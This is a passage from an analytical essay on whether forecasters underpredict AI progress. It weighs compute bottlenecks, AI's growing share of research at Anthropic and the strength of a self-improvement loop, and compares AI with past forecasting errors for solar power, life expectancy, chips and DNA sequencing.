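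A more serious objection is that compute for experiments, not labour, holds research back. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort with a standard formula from economics. With equal weights on compute and labour, which are only for illustration, it is:

research effort = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

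The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. The table shows what extra labour achieves when compute stays fixed.

| σ | Research effort with 10x the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6x | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x |

When σ is below 1, extra labour runs into a ceiling, and a loop that works only through labour eventually fizzles out.

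Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and compute, and got opposite results depending on how they measured compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee. When they used raw compute, σ was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. But researchers may need to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, and those tests get more expensive as the best models grow. When Whitfill and Wu instead used the number of such tests a company could run, σ was about zero.

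They don't know which version is right, and they had only 27 yearly observations. They also assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for experiments as for training, which is hard to reconcile with the later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. They warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed a lot over the years.

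Wiblin thinks Anthropic's own documents imply that the company values compute well above staff as a research input. He also relays an AI researcher's remark that some tasks that took a year of a PhD a decade ago now take an afternoon, thanks partly to shared code. That extra productivity has only kept progress roughly steady. This is a good reason to doubt that faster coding will cause explosive progress, but it is also an example of better tools making up for harder problems, which is all AI would have to do to keep a trend going.

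### Offsetting a compute slowdown

If training compute has grown 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, and compute growth then falls to 2.5x, efficiency has to grow 6x a year to keep effective compute on its old path. Because growth compounds, this doesn't require research to go twice as fast:

research pace needed = ln 6 ÷ ln 3 = 1.63

Making research about 1.6 times as fast would fully offset the slowdown. By Amdahl's law, AI could achieve this by doing 43% of the work 10 times faster. Extra labour could be enough even if compute is a fairly tight bottleneck, since ten times the labour gave a 1.8x speedup in the table with σ at 0.5.

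The required pace depends on how far compute growth falls and how fast efficiency was growing before. In the table, 3.6x is the rate if training runs stop getting longer, and 1.7x is the growth in compute purchases that Morgan Stanley's spending forecast implies for 2028.

| Compute growth after the slowdown | Pace needed if efficiency had grown 3x a year | Pace needed if efficiency had grown 10x a year |
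|---|---|---|
| 3.6x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 1.7x | 2.0x | 1.5x |
| 1x (none) | 2.5x | 1.7x |

These figures are too low if algorithmic progress itself depends on compute. If efficiency growth slowed in proportion to compute growth, it would fall from 3x to about 1.9x a year. AI would then have to make research 2.9 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which would require a tenfold speed-up on 72% of the work. The speed-up would also have to keep growing, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner.

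Such an offset would be almost impossible to detect from outside, because AI could be doing a great deal of research while the best ECI score rose at its usual rate. A forecaster who correctly predicted the compute slowdown and lowered the forecast to 7.5x a year would be too low by a factor of 8 after three years, while one who extended the old trend without considering inputs would be right.

### Evidence from Anthropic

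The most direct measure of AI's role in research is an Anthropic index described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It grades the company's AI research and development on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

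Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and noted in its post that its own models made the ratings. The index also measures shares of the work, and the same shares could go with different research speeds. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast, which isn't enough for the offset in the main example. If Claude instead did that 26% 10 times as fast and made the 64% on which it collaborated go 1.5 times as fast, research would go 1.8 times as fast overall, which is more than enough.

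Other figures from Anthropic have similar problems. Wiblin reports that each member of staff ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier, but a company can use only a limited amount of code. Claude Mythos Preview proposed a better research direction than Anthropic's researchers in 64% of cases, but the company had picked cases in which the researchers thought they had gone wrong. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, the model's proposal was better only 20% of the time. AI also judged which direction was better.

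Staff surveys are also weak evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey provided little information about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. That possibility matters for forecasts because the offset calculation requires only a modest acceleration.

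Results on capabilities are mixed. Progress at Anthropic returned to its old pace in the two months after Mythos Preview, even though staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. In July, Wiblin saw this as evidence against a lasting acceleration, but two months is a short period, and METR had more data for its November assessment.

METR estimates that progress is running at 1.9 times its earlier pace, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI, which implies that AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold. If capability rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, efficiency in the main example would have to be improving about 2.7 times as fast as before, well above the 1.6 times needed to offset the compute slowdown. The estimates are very uncertain, but they are the strongest evidence so far against premise 4, at least for one company.

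### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can make progress faster than before without the feedback loop being strong enough to keep accelerating it. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) estimate how far the loop is from being that strong. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have grown at the same rate, so each doubling of efficiency has needed a doubling of effort. In Epoch AI's data, a doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 points of extra capability double a company's research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point.

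For comparison, they use two Claude models that are 16 points apart. When the older one came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them 4 times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. In terms of the first table, h is 2 and s is about 1.5.

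Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would make the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) uses the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. That would mean AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and he admits that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI. He also argues that companies may need better AI just to maintain the current pace. If he's right, forecasters could underpredict progress even without an explosion, because they could expect a compute slowdown but leave out the AI labour that makes up for it.

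The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's surveys showed a coding speed-up of 1.25x, then 4x seven months later. If capability rose at the usual 14 ECI points a year, the speed-up grew by about 15% per point, which is right at the threshold. But Mythos was far ahead of the trend, so capability probably rose more between the surveys than it normally would in seven months. The project's correction for this lowers the figure to about 8%. These figures also cover only coding, which is one part of research.

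The threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than 3x a year and efficiency hasn't sped up to match, each doubling of effort raises efficiency by less than the calculation assumes, and the threshold is higher. In the METR note, two of the paper's authors call the estimates "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

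### Why extrapolation would fall short

Fitting a straight line to past growth assumes a constant growth rate, but a strong loop makes the rate rise. Suppose time horizons take four months to double at first, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year, a forecast based on a steady four-month doubling time would be too low by a factor of only 1.3, well within the error of METR's estimates. After two years, it would be too low by a factor of 6.5. Many forecasts made from the old trend will be far off by the time the change is clear in the data.

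The same arithmetic gives infinite growth after 40 months, so some limit would have to stop it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that extreme accelerations may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. Existing evidence isn't good enough for forecasting, and nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to publish.

A loop could also speed up progress in some skills much more than in others. To speed up its own development, AI mainly has to be good at improving algorithms, a task where a computer can often check the results. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in such narrow skills than across the economy. Forecasters would then underpredict results in mathematics and programming by much more than results in less well-defined work.

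In another feedback loop, better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening within AI companies. This loop threatens premise 2 more than premise 4 because it could prevent a compute slowdown. But chip production limits how many chips companies can buy, and Wiblin reports that the number of machines that print advanced chips grows only about 20% a year.

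### Forecasts that include the loop

The AI Futures Project builds the loop into its forecasts. Its model estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project used to base this date on METR's time horizons. In 2026 it began to put more weight on how much AI speeds up coding. In a simple version, the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate until the total speed-up reaches 20x:

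months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (current speed-up − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the current speed-up at 2x and the doubling time at five months, which gives 21 months. The other values in the table come from evidence he considered. A METR study suggested 1.04x, which METR thought was too low, and Anthropic's staff reported 4x.

| Current coding speed-up | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
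|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 months | 44 months |
| 2x | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4x | 9 months | 13 months |

The forecast ranges from nine months to almost four years, mostly because nobody knows how much AI helps with AI research today. If staff overestimate this help, a forecast based on their answers will put the date too early.

Counting AI's help twice has a similar effect. Recent progress already includes whatever AI contributed to it, so a forecaster who extends the recent trend and then adds a boost from AI will predict too much progress. The project found and corrected an error of this kind in its own forecasting model, which had treated current progress as what people would have achieved alone. It also changed the model so that a company has to train a new AI model before it benefits from better methods, which slowed the predicted acceleration.

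Some of the gains from using AI to improve AI are also limited. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, a piece of software already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, so AI can at most double its speed, however capable it becomes. Many easy improvements of this kind could produce a spurt of progress that ends once AI has found them. A forecaster who mistook the spurt for a new trend would overpredict later progress.

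The record of *AI 2027*, which relied heavily on the loop, shows that this risk is real. By mid-2026 the project judged progress to be running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It had also concluded that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario came out. Its current forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so deliberate pauses would make them too early as well.

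### The chance of a threefold acceleration

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

| Condition | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
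| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Both groups thought faster growth in physical compute was unlikely and expected any acceleration to come mainly from better post-training. If AI succeeded on month-long projects, the superforecasters' estimate would more than double, but the experts' would barely change. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on day-long tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more doubtful.

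The sample was tiny, and METR found signs that participants had understood the question differently. Their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

AI could also make forecasts wrong by accelerating progress far less than threefold. If effective compute had been growing 15x a year and physical compute kept growing 5x, efficiency would have to improve about six times as fast as before to triple the overall pace. But research that ran only 1.6 times as fast could make up for growth in physical compute falling from 5x to 2.5x a year, and the answer to the survey's question would still be no.

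## Other technologies that forecasters repeatedly underestimated

Forecasters have underestimated a few other kinds of progress for decades, long enough to see how the bias changed. Solar power kept growing, and the predictions of its best-known forecaster slowly came closer to the actual growth. Record life expectancy began to rise more slowly, and people who had learned to extrapolate the earlier trend then overestimated the gains.

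### Solar power and batteries

In its 2000 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency expected the world to have a total of 18 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. By 2025, the agency expected the world to install nearly 600 GW in a single year.

*A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* describes a chart by Auke Hoekstra that compares the projections in successive editions with actual installations. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to the latest figure, then projected that yearly installations would stay nearly flat.

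*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar generation had grown by 44% a year for three decades. If yearly installations grow at that rate, a forecast that holds them constant is too low by a factor of six in its fifth year. Raising the starting point corrects the old error, but the next forecast will be just as far off because it still assumes no growth.

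| IEA edition | What the agency expected | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW of solar in total by 2020 | Nearly 600 GW expected for 2025 alone |
| 2016 | Slower growth in renewables | Growth had increased every year for a decade |
| 2021 | 25% more growth in wind and solar than in its previous forecast | It had also raised its expectations in 2020 |
| 2024 | Four times as much solar generation by 2030 | About 25% growth a year, against 44% in the past |
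| 2025 | 3,600 GW of new solar from 2025 to 2030 | About 600 GW a year, the 2025 level |

The 2016 row comes from *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* (Carbon Brief), and the 2024 forecast comes from *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024). The average in the last row is calculated over six calendar years. If the period covers five, the average is 720 GW.

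The International Energy Agency (IEA) was still forecasting too low after some observers thought it had improved. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (July 2020) credited the agency with finally taking solar seriously. Later that year, the IEA changed its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar projects, which raised its long-term forecasts. In 2021 it still had to raise its short-term forecast by another 25%, as Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports.

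In October 2025 the IEA cut its five-year forecast for renewables by 5%, mostly because it expected less new solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). An unbiased forecaster should revise down about as often as up, because otherwise anyone could predict the direction of the next revision. A cut after so many increases suggests that the bias has shrunk. But the new forecast again implies little or no growth in yearly installations, so it may also be too low.

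The IEA underpredicted solar for about two decades. The error shrank because the agency adjusted its forecasts while solar was still growing fast. Its projections of total energy demand, by contrast, were mostly accurate, according to a study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022.

Climate modellers made a similar mistake about cost. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, by nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and no projection reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, costs in 2020 would have been 77% of their 2010 level, but they were about 20%. The modellers don't intend these projections as forecasts, though governments use them to plan.

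Part of the error came from floor costs, which are prices that the modellers assumed solar would never go below. They used these floors because, without some constraint, their models would have projected implausibly fast panel production. But prices fell below one floor after another, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that such floors exist.

The same kinds of models overestimated the cost of batteries and underestimated how many people would use them. When Way and colleagues wrote in 2022, battery costs had fallen by about 10% a year for several decades, and the decline had not slowed to match the forecasts.

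### Life expectancy

In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin calculated that average life expectancy could never exceed 64.75 years. He didn't know that women in New Zealand, excluding the Māori population, had already reached 65.93. Many other experts proposed limits over the following decades, and Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that life expectancy exceeded these limits an average of five years after publication. Jay Olshansky and others proposed one of the last, 85 years, in 1990. Japanese women reached it in 2002, according to N-IUSSP.

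Oeppen and Vaupel recommended extrapolation instead. The highest national life expectancy for women had risen in an almost straight line since 1840, by 0.243 years per year. If the trend continued, the record would reach 100 in about six decades.

The rise soon slowed. Japanese women had a life expectancy of 86.44 years in 2009, according to Yamaguchi (2010), and 87.33 in 2025, according to JILPT's *Recent Statistical Survey Reports, July 2026* (2026). They still rank first in the world by the Japanese government's count, but their life expectancy rose only 0.9 years in 16 years. The straight line would have added 3.9, so a forecast that extended it from 2009 would now be three years too high.

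COVID-19 may explain some of that shortfall, but gains in Western Europe had slowed before the pandemic. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, studied 450 regions and found that women gained about 72 days of life expectancy a year from 1992 to the mid-2000s but only 35 by 2018–2019. Gains slowed less in the leading regions, which Bonnet and colleagues find encouraging, but the highest life expectancy for women there still rose by only 48 days a year in the 2010s, little more than half of Oeppen and Vaupel's 89.

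*Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* argues that life expectancy never really rose at a constant pace, because the source of the gains kept changing. Progress against infectious disease raised it quickly, and later progress against heart disease raised it more slowly. Saving a child adds far more years than saving an old person, and once very few children die, few such gains are left.

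Studies that follow people born in the same year support this explanation. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) covers 23 rich countries. In the country with the highest life expectancy, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods give a rise of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year. In Switzerland, more than half the slowdown comes from deaths before age five. Those deaths are already on record, so that part doesn't depend on a forecast.

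Forecasters have a history of underestimating life expectancy, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of the forecasting methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they already knew. Some methods underestimated those lifespans. Errors of the same size could account for 13–79% of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, depending on the method. The slowdown in life expectancy gains is probably real, but some of the forecasts may exaggerate it.

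Gains in life expectancy slowed, but the old pessimistic forecasts still proved too low. In 1997 Japan officially forecast a life expectancy of 82.95 years for men and women combined in 2050. A simple average of the figures for men and women reached 83.0 in 2009, 41 years early. Oeppen and Vaupel preferred a forecast of 90.91 for 2050, based on how fast death rates had fallen since 1950. Japan's average was 84.3 in 2025, so reaching 90.91 by 2050 would require annual gains about three times as large as those since 2009.

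Experts underpredicted life expectancy for about seven decades, and the bias ended mainly because the trend slowed. Their old forecasts were still too low, but forecasters who had switched to extrapolating the trend became too optimistic.

### Chips and DNA sequencing

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. People have often declared it finished too early. Single processors did stop getting much faster in the mid-2000s, but chipmakers continued to fit more transistors on each chip and used them to run several processors side by side.

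Forecasters who expected chip progress to end altogether underpredicted transistor counts, while those who extrapolated past gains in processor speed overpredicted speed. Keeping transistor counts growing also took many more researchers than it had in the early 1970s.

The trend in DNA sequencing costs broke more abruptly. From 2008 the cost fell faster than the rate of Moore's law, then levelled off for years. Anyone who extrapolated from the steep decline would have expected sequencing to become far cheaper than it did.

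Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to judge how surprising such a stall should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend, so that it falls by a steady amount each year plus or minus a random shock. If shocks in different years are unrelated, the expected squared error of a forecast is roughly:

squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

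K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of years of past data. The first term in the brackets grows because shocks accumulate. The second grows because a short record gives only a rough estimate of the trend, and any error in that estimate compounds.

To test this, they made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the data available at a chosen date in the past. The errors grew with the forecast horizon, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Unusually good or bad years tend to cluster, and a corrected formula that allows for this matched the results well.

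Putting their estimates for four technologies into the corrected formula gives the chance that costs will be no lower after five years:

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Yearly shock (K) | Chance of no fall over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | About 14% |
| Computer memory | 36% | 0.38 | About 3% |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 0.1% or less |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | About 7% |

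The cost of DNA sequencing fell the fastest of all 53 technologies, but so unevenly that a five-year stall was not very surprising. A similar stall in the cost of transistors would have been extremely surprising. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster generally also have larger random departures from their trends.

Simple extrapolations showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, they predicted slightly faster progress than actually occurred. They therefore avoided the long run of underprediction in the IEA's solar forecasts.

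### When production grows more slowly

Farmer and Lafond's method uses only the passage of time, so it can't say what happens when an input slows. Way and colleagues use another rule, Wright's law, which links cost to the total amount that manufacturers have ever produced:

cost = constant × (total production)^(−b)

If total solar production grows by 44% a year and costs fall by 10% a year, b is about 0.29. If growth in that total then slows to 20% a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, costs fall by about 5% a year instead of 10%. This is premise 3 of the fading argument applied to solar panels.

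Past data barely test it, because successful technologies often grow exponentially at a steady rate for decades, and during that time the two rules give almost the same forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one in the same direction. AI researchers have the same difficulty with compute and algorithms, which have also grown together.

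### Why these cases are not a fair sample

People remember the forecasts for solar power and life expectancy because they were so wrong. Way and colleagues point out that the vast majority of technologies don't get steadily cheaper. After adjusting for inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago. The cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide hasn't fallen in 50 years of commercial use.

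Forecasters can overestimate progress for just as long. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI also overestimated progress on hydrogen and on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

Even Farmer and Lafond's sample favours extrapolation. They began with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data existed, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. The famous cases can therefore help explain how a bias ends, but they are weak evidence of how often a fast trend continues.

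### Four features that affect how a bias ends

The cases differ in whether a physical limit was close, whether lower costs brought in more customers, whether one source of improvement could replace another, and how forecasters responded to their mistakes.

| Case | Known physical limit | Lower cost expands demand | Substitutable sources of improvement | How forecasters revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
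| Solar and batteries | None that costs have reached | Yes | Many separate innovations | The IEA updated its starting point for years before changing its assumptions |
| Life expectancy | Child deaths can't fall below zero; the limit in old age is disputed | No | Yes, but later sources were slower | Many set new limits; others extrapolated shortly before the slowdown |
| DNA sequencing | None nearby | Yes | Too few to prevent a stall | No clear record |
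| Chips | Heat limits speed; atoms limit size | Yes | Yes, including more processors per chip | Many predicted the end too early |
| AI | None known for overall ability | Yes, though the best models cost more and more to train | Yes, so far | Some extrapolate recent trends; others expect much slower progress |

Most of the limits that forecasters relied on turned out not to exist. Cost floors for solar power and ceilings on life expectancy were guesses about where progress should stop. The limits that did matter came from specific mechanisms, such as heat in a processor or the small number of child deaths left to prevent. The shortage of chips and power is therefore a better reason to expect slower AI progress than a general sense that the current pace can't last. But developers may find a way around a limit on one input, as they did with the limit on processor speed.

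Solar power and chips kept improving partly because cheaper products attracted buyers, whose money paid for more production and research. AI has a similar loop, since the cost of a given level of performance is falling quickly and revenue is growing. But the cost of training the best models has risen about 3.5x a year, while a solar manufacturer can keep cutting costs without making each new factory several times as expensive as the last. AI developers therefore depend more on investors' willingness to fund the next model before knowing what it will earn.

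AI developers have so far been successful at replacing one source of improvement with another. When pre-training slowed, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning took over, and the best ECI score then rose about twice as fast as before. The history of life expectancy shows that a replacement can be weaker. After most childhood infections had been brought under control, medicine found new ways to extend life, but they added years more slowly.

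AI looks most mixed in how forecasters revise their predictions. The LEAP panel's median expert resembles the IEA, accepting AI's current level but predicting much slower growth from there. Cotra and many of the AI Digest respondents are closer to Oeppen and Vaupel, because they base their forecasts on the trend itself. Forecasters who use the trend are more likely to overpredict if AI progress slows, but if it doesn't, those who expect slower growth could keep underpredicting for years, even if they update their starting point every time.

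AI resembles chips more than the other cases. It has strong demand and several sources of improvement, and its clearest limits apply to particular inputs. If the resemblance holds, forecasters are unlikely to stop underpredicting every measure at once. They could overpredict one, as they did with processor speed, while still underpredicting another.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The main difference is that AI ability has no natural unit. A watt of solar capacity is the same in 2026 as it was in 1980, but an ECI point or an hour of time horizon depends on which tasks the test contains, so a change of test can look like a change in the trend. Farmer and Lafond also lacked good units for products such as televisions, whose quality improved as their price fell, and thought better units would probably have made their forecasts more accurate.

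AI's record is also very short. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, uncertainty about the trend and future shocks contribute equally to the error when a forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the trend contributes more. Their solar forecast used 33 years of data, whereas the faster trend in time horizons began around 2024, so a forecast for the end of the decade based only on that trend is already past that point.

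Progress in AI is also faster. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, the compute needed for a fixed result falls by 67% annually, faster than the cost of any technology in Farmer and Lafond's data. If their relationship between speed and volatility holds slightly beyond that data, AI progress would probably deviate from its trend by more than a factor of two in a typical year. Even an unbiased forecast could then be far off, and observers would need many forecasts to tell bias from bad luck.

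Finally, AI may eventually do much of the research that improves it. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, but none of the other technologies could take over most of the work of inventing its successor. The historical record therefore can't show how well extrapolation performs when that happens.
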